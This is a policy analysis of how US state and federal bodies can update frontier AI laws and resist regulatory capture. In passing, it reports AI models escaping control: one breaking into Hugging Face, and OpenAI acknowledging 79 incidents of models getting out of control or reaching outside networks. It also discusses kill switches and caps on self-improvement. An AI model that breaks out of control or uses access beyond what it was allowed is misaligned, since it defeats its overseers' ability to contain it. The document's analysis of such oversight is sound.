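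These figures are very uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Models also do worse when success is a matter of judgment. METR asked some models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

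Even a perfect estimate would measure how fast AI advances, not how fast a law fails. A 72-hour reporting deadline and whistleblower protection work equally well whether models can handle a one-hour task or a one-year task. A compute threshold does go out of date, but how fast depends on the size of training runs and the efficiency of algorithms. The gap in California's definition of a critical safety incident was there from the day the state enacted it, but nobody had to face it until a model was capable enough to break into another company. If AI progresses faster, legislators will discover such mistakes sooner and have less time to correct them before they matter.

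### Waiting for the next session

The obvious way to update a law is to amend it in the next session. This requires a sponsor, a drafting lawyer and a majority, all of which a small legislature has, so the main drawback is delay.

California's response to the break-in shows how long a correction can take. OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21, 2026. The legislature was still passing bills 40 days later, but it didn't change the definition of an incident, and the next session began on December 7. Most California bills take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If legislators correct the definition in 2027 on the usual schedule, the correction will apply from January 2028, more than 17 months after the break-in. At METR's faster rate, time horizons would grow more than 25-fold over those months.

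A legislature with a short session doesn't necessarily take longer to correct a rule. Utah's HB 286 would have taken effect two months after the session ended, so if somebody found a mistake in January, Utah could correct it by May. Correcting a mistake found in April would take about 13 months, or possibly more than two years in a state where the legislature meets every other year.

In California, a bill with an urgency clause takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, rather than after the usual wait, but two-thirds of each chamber must vote for it. SB 53 would have met that threshold, with 59 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 29 of 40 in the Senate. Urgency clauses cost no money, but they let just over a third of either chamber block a bill or bargain over it. They also don't help when the legislature isn't meeting.

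A special session solves that problem but costs more, because the state has to bring back members and staff. In a part-time legislature, many members also have to leave their other jobs. In Texas, only the governor can call a special session and choose its subjects. A special session also does not create agreement among legislators. Colorado's 2025 special session only postponed the law that legislators had hoped to fix.

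### Other ways to update a law

A legislature can also arrange for somebody else to update the law, or for the law to come back to it automatically.

| Method | Staff and money needed | Who controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment in the next session | A sponsor and a drafter | Legislature and governor | Nobody notices the flaw, or opponents use the bill to weaken other provisions |
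| Urgency clause or special session | Nothing extra for the clause, a full recall for the session | A supermajority, or whoever may call the session | Members don't agree in time |
| Delegation to an agency | Permanent specialists | The agency, within limits the legislature sets | The agency lacks expertise or doesn't act |
| Reference to outside standards | Almost nothing | The standards body | The standard is missing, slow or too friendly to industry |
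| Required yearly review | A few analysts | The reviewing agency advises and the legislature decides | Legislators ignore the advice |
| Expiry date | A full debate at each renewal | The legislature | A good law lapses |
| Duties based on the developer's own framework | Someone to read each new version | The company | The company weakens its promises |

In practice, delegating the power to update a rule is very different from requiring a yearly review of it. According to the California Assembly Privacy Committee, the July 2025 version of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The final act replaced this with a yearly review. Starting by January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the main definitions, but only the legislature can make them. If legislators adopted a January 2027 recommendation on the usual schedule,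 it would take effect in January 2028. They don't have to vote on the department's recommendations, so even good ones may have no effect.

If a law has an expiry date, the legislature must vote to keep it. Texas has set expiry dates for its state agencies since 1977, and the legislature must normally renew or abolish each one after 12 years. That is far too long for a frontier AI rule, but a two-year limit would give opponents regular chances to end the law by letting it lapse. The compute threshold can't expire on its own, because almost every duty in the law depends on it.

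A legislature could instead write a formula for the threshold into the law, as many governments do when they adjust tax brackets for inflation. A threshold that started at 10^26 operations and rose 4.6-fold each year, the growth rate in Epoch AI's median scenario, would reach about 2.1 × 10^27 after two years. This approach needs no staff or delegation, and would keep the law focused on the largest training runs. But a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered in the second year, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. A formula therefore suits a law meant to warn the public about the newest models better than a law meant to cover every dangerous model.

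The developer's own framework can change fastest. A company that finds a new danger in March can add a test for it in April, and Illinois requires large frontier developers to update their frameworks at least yearly. A new version can also be weaker than the last, so the state should at least have someone compare the two. Ordinary text-comparison software would find the changes in seconds, and one technically trained person could read them in an afternoon.

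### Constitutional limits on delegation

State constitutions limit how much lawmaking a legislature can delegate, and courts apply those limits differently in each state. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that legislators must settle the fundamental policy themselves but may let others fill in the details if there are suitable safeguards. New York's highest court was stricter in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), striking down a state health council's smoking restrictions partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject.

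New York gave its new AI office power to make rules under the RAISE Act. *Boreali* suggests that the office could specify what an incident report must contain, but probably couldn't ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed that ban in 2025 and then dropped it in negotiations with the governor.

Courts can be more suspicious when the power goes to a private body. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a foundation run by cotton growers charge other growers for a campaign against the boll weevil, an insect pest. A Texas law that let a private auditing group decide what counts as a safe frontier model might fail for similar reasons. A law requiring a company to follow its own safety framework is probably easier to defend, because the company binds only itself.

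State courts disagree about whether a law can adopt an outside standard along with its future changes. *Kugler* upheld a measure that tied firefighters' pay in the city of Alhambra to pay in Los Angeles, even though Los Angeles could change its pay later. Courts in some other states let a legislature adopt an outside text only as it stands on the day of the vote. In such a state, a law that gave "frontier model" the same meaning as in California law would keep the old meaning after California changed its definition.

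Careful drafting can avoid most of these problems. A legislature could tell an agency to adjust the compute threshold so that it covers the most capable models, to keep it between 10^25 and 10^28 operations, and to publish its reasons. The legislature would still set the policy, and a court could check whether the agency had followed its instructions. A bare power to "redefine frontier model as necessary" would be much easier to challenge.

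### The offices that run the three laws

California divides the work among its Office of Emergency Services, its Department of Technology, the attorney general and the Government Operations Agency, which is responsible for the planned public computing cluster, CalCompute. New York assigns nearly everything except enforcement to its new office at the Department of Financial Services. Illinois splits the work between its Emergency Management Agency and its attorney general, and will leave much of the checking to outside auditors.

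The offices have published very little so far. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the first review of its definitions and the first public summary of incident reports are not due until January 2027. The CalCompute plan is due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists no filing yet. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. None of the three states appears to have published staffing or budget figures for its frontier AI work, so it is hard to say whether any of the offices could do more than file what companies send.

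New York and Illinois charge developers fees, so their offices depend less on the yearly budget than California's do. California's emergency office knows how to respond to earthquakes and wildfires, and it has begun hiring AI specialists, including Michael Chen, who worked on Carnegie's report.

In that report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify several choices that California's officials still have to make: which companies the law covers, how detailed a safety framework must be, and how to triage incident reports. Officials can use such choices to update a law in practice without changing its text. For example, if the state announced that a framework should name the tests a company uses and the results that would stop a release, most companies would probably comply, even though SB 53 arguably doesn't require that much.

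Triage of incident reports may be the most urgent task. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has acknowledged 79 incidents in which models got out of control or gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). One official could read 79 reports, but deciding which ones require a phone call that night takes someone who understands both the model and the system it entered.

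Singer and colleagues describe a wider evidence dilemma: governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, which works only if the evidence reaches legislators. Incident reports are confidential, so for most of 2026 legislators depended on the news, companies' announcements and outside investigations. On October 27, an Assembly committee held an oversight hearing on the results of SB 53 and questioned company executives about loss of control over AI agents. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that members promised more bills and asked the companies to help write them.

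### Building a supply of auditors

The two auditing laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 prepare for stricter rules without imposing them on developers. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

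California legislators had already tried to require independent audits of AI. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists four bills whose earlier versions included this requirement. SB 53 and a bill on companion chatbots became law without it, the governor vetoed a third bill, and the fourth was still pending with the requirement removed. Trade groups had objected that an AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent." The bills SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to remove that objection.

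SB 813 lost many of its powers on the way to the governor, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

| Version | Who runs the system | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Attorney general | License private regulators, make rules and charge fees. Developers of certified models are presumed careful if someone sues |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Designate verification organizations, make rules and charge fees |
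| June 2026 | A seven-member commission | Set minimum and advanced safety standards, and review them at least yearly |
| Final act, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Set criteria for verification organizations, and review them "regularly" |

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. This was a reasonable objection to such a broad commission, but it would be weaker against one that dealt only with frontier models. The final act requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups add expertise, but some of their members work for companies with an interest in the outcome.

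The duty to update also became weaker. The commission would have had to review its standards at least once a year, but the act requires the agency to do so only "regularly", which could mean every three years. The act appropriates no money and no longer lets the state charge fees, so the agency will need money from the ordinary budget. Developers also don't have to hire a verification organization under the act. California will therefore have criteria for good auditors before it has a law requiring frontier developers to use one, whereas Illinois will require developers to use an auditor without having set any criteria.

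A proposed ballot initiative would have gone much further by creating an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Such a commission could update its own rules year-round. But California's legislature can't amend a voter-approved law unless the law allows it or voters approve the change, so a mistake in the initiative itself could be harder to fix than one in an ordinary statute.

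### From executive order to new bills

Governor Newsom's response to the break-in began nine days after he signed SB 813. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, moved the deadline for the criteria for verification organizations from January 1, 2028, to May 1, 2027. It set a deadline of December 1, 2027, for the first steps on auditors under AB 1405, which had required a registry by 2029. The order also gave the Government Operations Agency 59 days to report on whether four changes to the law were feasible and likely to work:

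- placing verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers;
- requiring independent checks of frameworks, model reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing tests of whether it works;
- adding loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones to the definition of a critical safety incident.

The last change would close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the kill switch revives part of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

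The agency consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the agency's recommendations, which go beyond the four questions. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input.

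State-set standards would be a major change from SB 53. They would stop companies from choosing easy standards for themselves, but they would also give the state the hardest technical work. The state would have to decide which tests show that a model can't help make a biological weapon, and revise that decision whenever the tests or the models improved. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have to find people who can do this work.

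KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced on December 7, the first day of the new session, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, sponsored by Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project, has the most unusual updating method. According to Focal News, leading developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety work and more capable models, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that a company spends on recursive self-improvement, and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period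 every three months.

At the faster rate, METR's measure grows about 1.8-fold in three months and tenfold in a year. Quarterly adjustment is therefore the first method in these laws and bills that roughly keeps up with the technology. It would also demand the most from the state, because the office would have to make a difficult technical decision four times a year. Billions of dollars would depend on that decision, and the companies would hold most of the evidence.

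A cap on the share of chips used for self-improvement also doesn't limit the number used. Under a 10% cap, a developer with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 of them for self-improvement. If it expanded to 300,000 chips, it could use 30,000, and the office would have to cut the cap to about 3.3% to keep the number at 10,000. The share would also be hard to measure. When an AI agent fixes a bug in the software that trains the next model, a company could call the work self-improvement or routine maintenance.

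Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest. Unlike a fixed threshold, a ranking never goes out of date. But a company can calculate its own training compute in advance, while its rank depends on what its competitors are doing in secret. The bill would therefore stay current better than SB 53, but it would be harder to determine which companies it covers unless the final text specifies how to rank them.

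California produced a bill less than five months after the announcement of the break-in, and did much of the work while the legislature wasn't meeting. This shows how useful an executive order can be between sessions, though it doesn't mean the bill is sound or will pass.

### What a part-time state could afford

A governor in a state with a part-time legislature could copy that process with few resources. Newsom's order needed an existing agency, four outside experts and two months. If a governor issued a similar order in September, a legislature that meets in January would have technical advice before its first hearing and could spend its short session on the text instead of finding out what had changed.

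A yearly review is also practical, especially if it starts from other states' work. An official in Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy could read California's review each January and report which changes Utah should adopt. That might take a week or two. The timing is awkward, because California's recommendations are due in January, when many legislatures will already have begun their sessions. A small state could also accept audits from the verification organizations that California designates, so that it would not have to judge auditors' qualifications itself.

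Running a specialist office is harder, though hiring may be a bigger problem than money. Suppose an office of four specialists costs $1 million a year, split equally among ten large frontier developers. Each would pay $100,000, or at most 0.02% of its yearly revenue. If all 14 part-time states did the same, each developer would still pay less than 0.3%. But those states would have to hire 56 specialists in competition with AI companies, larger states and the federal government. It would make more sense for several states to share one office, even if they kept separate laws and attorneys general.

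A small state probably lacks the capacity to set safety standards, adjust a cap every quarter or order emergency shutdowns. To order a shutdown, a state needs people available year-round who can judge within hours whether a model is dangerous. If a state with a part-time legislature enacted a shutdown power without such people, it would have to rely on the company's judgment or another state's.

The limited power to adjust a threshold is much more realistic, and it is most valuable in states such as Montana and North Dakota, whose legislatures meet every other year. An attorney general could use it perhaps once between sessions, after comparing the threshold with California's and asking a university computer scientist to check the reasoning. The state would not have to wait two years to change one number, and legislators could reverse the decision when they returned.

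## Federal agency capture compared with influence on state legislatures

A federal agency could employ the year-round specialists that a small state lacks, which is one of the main arguments for regulating frontier AI in Washington. But companies could then lobby a single office year after year. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation steadily shifts towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's, and most complaints about it concern federal agencies. Congress hasn't yet created a frontier AI regulator, so the evidence comes from other industries and from pending bills.

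### Why industries get the rules they want

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The article became the classic statement of regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used that phrase in it.

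Stigler's explanation depends on who has a reason to pay attention. When he wrote, the federal government limited oil imports, which by his figures cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was about $25 per person, too little to make most people study oil policy or change their vote. For an oil refiner, the same policy could be worth millions. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry with that much at stake will supply both to whoever protects the policy. A representative who opposes the policy makes a determined enemy of the industry and gains very few votes.

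Stigler also expected powerful industries to prefer rules that keep competitors out over cash subsidies. A subsidy would have cost the public less than the import limits, but it would have drawn in new refiners to claim a share. Frontier AI companies can't easily use the state laws to keep competitors out, because most newcomers are exempt from the heaviest duties.

One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits, especially where they carried freight over short distances and trucks could take their business. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. To look for a wider pattern, Stigler fitted this equation to data from the 48 states:

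weight limit = a + b × trucks on farms + c × average rail haul + d × share of good roads

The weight limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles in the average rail haul. Limits were also higher where farmers owned more trucks and the roads were better. The three factors accounted for half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. These results fit the theory, although a correlation can't show what the railroads did in each state. Stigler also tested when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, but he called those results "not robust."

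Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that both sets of rules came mostly from state legislatures rather than agencies. Critics of federal agencies now routinely cite Stigler's article, but much of its evidence is about industries winning favorable laws from states.

### What counts as proof of capture

An industry can benefit from a rule because the regulator made a mistake, or because the rule also serves the public. Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture too readily, and they ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

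- say what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant to cause the change, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few claims meet all three conditions. The claim that companies captured California's rule on stolen model weights meets the first two, because the late amendment to SB 53 reduced the number of thefts companies must report and gave the state less warning. Capture is plausible but unproven, because nobody has shown who asked for the amendment.

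Capture also comes in degrees. In the same book, Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, distinguish weak capture from strong capture with a small piece of arithmetic. In its simplest form:

net benefit = B − K − C

Here B is a regulation's benefit to the public, K is its cost, and C is what the public loses through capture. Suppose audits of frontier developers produced $500 million a year in benefits and cost $200 million. If companies secured lenient auditors and the public lost $100 million worth of safety, the audits would still have a net benefit of $200 million a year. This is weak capture, and repealing the audits would make things worse. If more lenient auditors raised the loss to $400 million, the audits would do $100 million of net harm. This is strong capture, and the state should repeal or completely replace the requirement.

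Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. They also think industries now try to weaken or remove rules more often than they seek rules that keep out competitors. They call it "corrosive capture" when an industry succeeds in weakening or removing rules. In one of their examples, two federal banking regulators ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and savings institutions they supervised. A federal AI agency with the power to override state laws could do something similar, even if Congress meant it to be strict.

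### When only the company understands the subject

An agency can end up favoring an industry without bribes, threats or job offers. McCarty (2014), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, looked at complex industries such as finance, where even a well-meaning regulator needs information that only the companies have. He later modeled this problem mathematically in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows each policy's effects, but the agency can learn about them only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself.

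In the model, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants as the subject becomes more complex. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears that the agency will take advantage of what it learns.

Frontier AI closely resembles the model. Each developer designs its own safety tests and describes them in its own framework, and officials learn from these frameworks which tests are possible. If a regulator made a company's most demanding test a legal requirement, the company might be less willing to design another. But the model leaves out independent groups such as METR, which can give a government information that a developer would rather withhold.

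A part-time legislature depends on companies for information even more than an agency would, because it knows less and has less time to learn. But under McCarty's argument, a rule shaped by the industry's information may still serve the public better than a ban or no rule at all.

### What studies of federal agencies have found

Before a federal agency issues most kinds of rule, it must publish a draft, invite public comments, and respond to the significant ones. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters asked for with how each rule changed between the draft and the final version. Agencies tended to move towards what businesses wanted, but not towards what other commenters wanted. Businesses also had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the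 comments.

That is about 50 comments per rule, so most of these rules attracted little public attention. A frontier AI rule would attract far more. The study also doesn't show whether the changes were bad, since a railroad that points out an error in a draft can influence the rule without capturing the agency.

Companies can influence a rule more before the draft comes out, when fewer people are watching. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. They used the agency's files to count informal contacts, such as meetings, calls and letters, before it published each draft. Industry had about 170 times as many as public interest groups. Companies and trade groups also sent most of the formal comments on the published drafts, while public interest groups commented on only about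 half of the rules.

Some of this contact was justified because the law required the agency to base its limits on the plants that already controlled their pollution best, so it needed data from the companies that ran them. The count also measures access rather than influence, but access on that scale makes possible what the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture", in which officials come to share the industry's view of a problem and sincerely believe that they are serving the public. Officials regulating frontier AI would face the same risk, since most of the people who can explain a new model to them work for its developer.

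The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case of an agency depending on a company's own experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees carry out safety checks on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had initially given Boeing responsibility for 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and for 79 of 91 by late 2016. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made this software much more powerful during development but did not fully inform the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to know about it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

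Congress helped shape this arrangement at the FAA. Weeks before the first crash, it passed a law that encouraged the agency to delegate more to manufacturers, and it tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who do the checking only in December 2020. Many people called the Minerals Management Service captured after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Moss and Carpenter describe research by the political scientist Christopher Carrigan, who found that voters and elected legislators had also pushed the service to favor the industry. Moving a decision from a legislature to an agency doesn't remove the influence of the legislature or of the companies that lobby it.

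Some agencies have nevertheless resisted industry influence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later helped lead California's AI working group, compared three federal public health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. He found that the health agencies were more independent, and attributed this partly to their own scientific expertise and their alliances with many different groups. A study of mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that regulators enforced the rules more aggressively after well-publicized disasters, and that political appointees affected enforcement independently of the industry.

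Other accusations of capture have turned out to be weak. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasters, and historians often attributed this to existing stations that wanted to keep out rivals. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had improperly influenced the decision. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported it, because it kept reception clear and costs down.

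These cases show that agencies can avoid capture, but not how often they do, because researchers chose the cases for their interest rather than at random. The health agencies' record is the most relevant to AI because their scientists gave them knowledge that didn't come from the companies. The FAA also had its own engineers, but it let Boeing's engineers do most of the checking.

### A federal agency and a part-time legislature compared

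*Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai, 2019) lists contacts with regulators, movement between government and industry, and the threat of court challenges among the ways industries influence agencies. A legislature is less exposed to the threat of court challenges but more exposed to campaign money. The studies above cover only agencies, so the final column of the table is a judgment based on how agencies and legislatures work.

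| | Federal agency | Part-time legislature | Which is more open to industry influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Permanent specialists, if it can hire them | Few or none on AI | Legislature |
| Public record of contacts | Comments are public, but many early meetings are not | Hearings are public, but most talks about drafting are not | Legislature, slightly |
| Duty to give reasons | Must explain a rule and answer significant comments | None | Legislature |
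| Court review | Judges can reject a badly reasoned rule | Judges mostly ask whether a law is constitutional | Depends on who sues |
| Movement to industry | AI companies want to hire its specialists | Few members get such offers, but many have outside jobs | Agency, on AI |
| Campaign money | Indirect, through the president and Congress | Direct | Legislature |
| Bodies to win over | One, plus the officials above it | Usually two chambers and a governor in each state | Agency |

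Federal agencies' biggest advantage may be their duty to give reasons. If an agency had proposed to limit reports of stolen weights to thefts that result in death or injury, it would have had to publish the change, explain it and answer critics who asked how a company could know that a theft had led to an injury. California's legislature made this change by amendment and did not have to explain it. A small legislature could copy part of the federal practice with little effort by requiring sponsors to attach a paragraph of reasons to any late change in a technical definition.

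Courts enforce federal agencies' duty to explain their decisions. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to scrap a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because the agency had not properly explained why. The ruling went against the car industry, which had opposed the requirement. A state legislature could have repealed the same rule without giving a reason, and nobody could have sued over the lack of one.

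But companies can use the courts too, and they can better afford to. An agency that expects a lawsuit over every strict rule may write milder ones. Since 2024, federal judges have stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If Congress told an AI agency to prevent "unacceptable risk" without defining it, a developer could ask a judge to adopt a narrower meaning than the agency's. A state legislature can settle such a dispute by amending its own law, though it may have to wait for the next session.

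Staff moving to industry is a bigger danger for a frontier AI agency than for most agencies, because the specialists it needs are the people frontier developers most want to hire, at salaries no government can match. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, but it doesn't stop them from working for a company the agency regulates. Legislators in Utah or Montana are unlikely to get job offers from frontier developers, so their conflicts of interest are more likely to come from the jobs they already have, like those of the legislators who work in insurance.

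A well-staffed agency is better protected from industry influence than a part-time legislature in most respects. The protection is weaker in practice, because public comments and court review only help if somebody other than the industry uses them. On the air-pollution rules, public interest groups often did not use them. Safety groups would surely take part in a rule on frontier AI, but they might struggle to keep up with the many small technical decisions that followed.

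### Is it harder to capture fifty legislatures?

A company that wants to avoid strict rules altogether has to get its way in every state that might pass them. Suppose it has an 80% chance of winning in each legislature, independently of the others. Its chance of winning in all n legislatures is then 0.8^n.

| Legislatures | Chance that the company wins in all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
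| 10 | 11% |
| 50 | About 1 in 70,000 |

The 80% figure is hypothetical, but the pattern holds for any figure below 100%. The best argument for leaving frontier AI regulation to the states is that one determined legislature can defeat a company that has won everywhere else, as long as developers must obey that state's law to do business there.

The argument fails if legislatures copy each other. If 47 states took their text from the other three, the company would need only three victories, and its chance of winning everywhere would rise from 1 in 70,000 to about half. The three enacted frontier laws already share most of their wording, and OpenAI has said it wants more states to match them. Copying can leave far fewer than fifty independent decisions, but it needn't favor the companies, since a strict text can spread as easily as a lenient one.

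The weakest legislatures are probably easier to influence, judging by the research on model bills, but on frontier AI a company gains less from influencing them because a lenient law in Utah doesn't excuse a developer from California's law. Banks, by contrast, have sometimes been able to choose a lenient regulator by changing their legal form, which Carpenter and Moss call regulatory arbitrage. A weak legislature can still harm its own state's residents, for instance by passing a liability shield that stops them from suing. It could also pass a law that a company then promotes as a model elsewhere.

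Research on dividing power between regulators is also mixed. Moss and Carpenter cite the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who argued that several regulators are harder to capture than one because each holds only part of the information and a company has to reach a deal with all of them. But if McCarty is right, the main problem in a complex industry is that regulators know too little, and dividing them leaves each with even less expertise. Together, these arguments suggest that states should share technical specialists but keep separate legislatures and attorneys general, so that a company can't get its way in every state by winning over one official.

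If Congress preempts state frontier AI laws, a company needs only one favorable decision instead of fifty, and no state can make up for a weak federal rule. Whether federal law lets states set stricter rules therefore matters more than the choice between a federal agency and the states.

### The federal AI body and three bills

The nearest thing to a federal frontier AI agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it began with only a few dozen staff. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Congress has not given it the power to set binding safety standards or block a model's release.

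The White House has used less formal methods. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a self-regulatory framework. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

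An agreement like this can take effect much faster than a statute, but it lacks most of the defenses against capture. Officials don't have to publish a draft, answer comments or give a judge their reasons. A president can also drop the agreement or enforce it selectively, which gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would create a more permanent arrangement. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

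| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Government-set safety standards and the power to block a release |
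| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline of the bill on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is the bill's only Republican backer. The FAA let Boeing employees act for the government, whereas the SAFE AI Act would put the government's own experts inside AI companies to test models. These experts could see a model before the developer used it, even internally, and would not rely on the company's account of its tests.

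Evaluators would still spend their working days among the developer's staff, so cultural capture would be a danger. The agency could reduce it by moving evaluators between companies every year or two and having a second team challenge their conclusions. Kwak recommends official "devil's advocates" of this kind. The independent organizations in the other two bills raise the same problem as the Illinois audits if developers choose and pay them.

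The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. This is far more power than any state agency has over frontier developers, and it would give them a strong reason to try to capture CAISI. Billions of dollars could depend on where a few dozen specialists set a limit, using evidence that mostly comes from the companies. McCarty's model predicts that the limit would move towards what the companies want unless CAISI had other sources of information.

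Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. At METR's faster rate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow 32-fold in those 18 months.

All three bills leave stronger state laws in place, which is a recent change. In June, a draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first FRONTIER Act followed on July 23, two days after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. It proposed uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a September letter released by the advocacy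 group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), dozens of organizations and individuals asked the Senate for government-set safety standards that states could exceed. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

If Congress passed one of these bills as it stands, the states could act as a check on a captured federal agency and also take part in its rulemaking. In later research on the Transportation Department, Susan Webb Yackee found that comments from state and local officials may counterbalance those from business. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, could tell a federal agency when a proposed rule left out a type of incident that companies kept reporting.

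### Congress has few AI specialists too

A strong federal agency depends on a sound federal law, and Congress has some of the same weaknesses as state legislatures. Its members have far more staff than state legislators do, but most of those staff handle constituents' problems, communications or a wide range of policies. Congress had its own scientific advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. It can still ask for help from the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, which set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. This gives Congress much more help than Utah's legislature has, but neither body writes bills.

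Congress is also slow, even though it meets for most of the year. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Utah's short session leaves little time to check a bill, but a long session doesn't guarantee that Congress will act.

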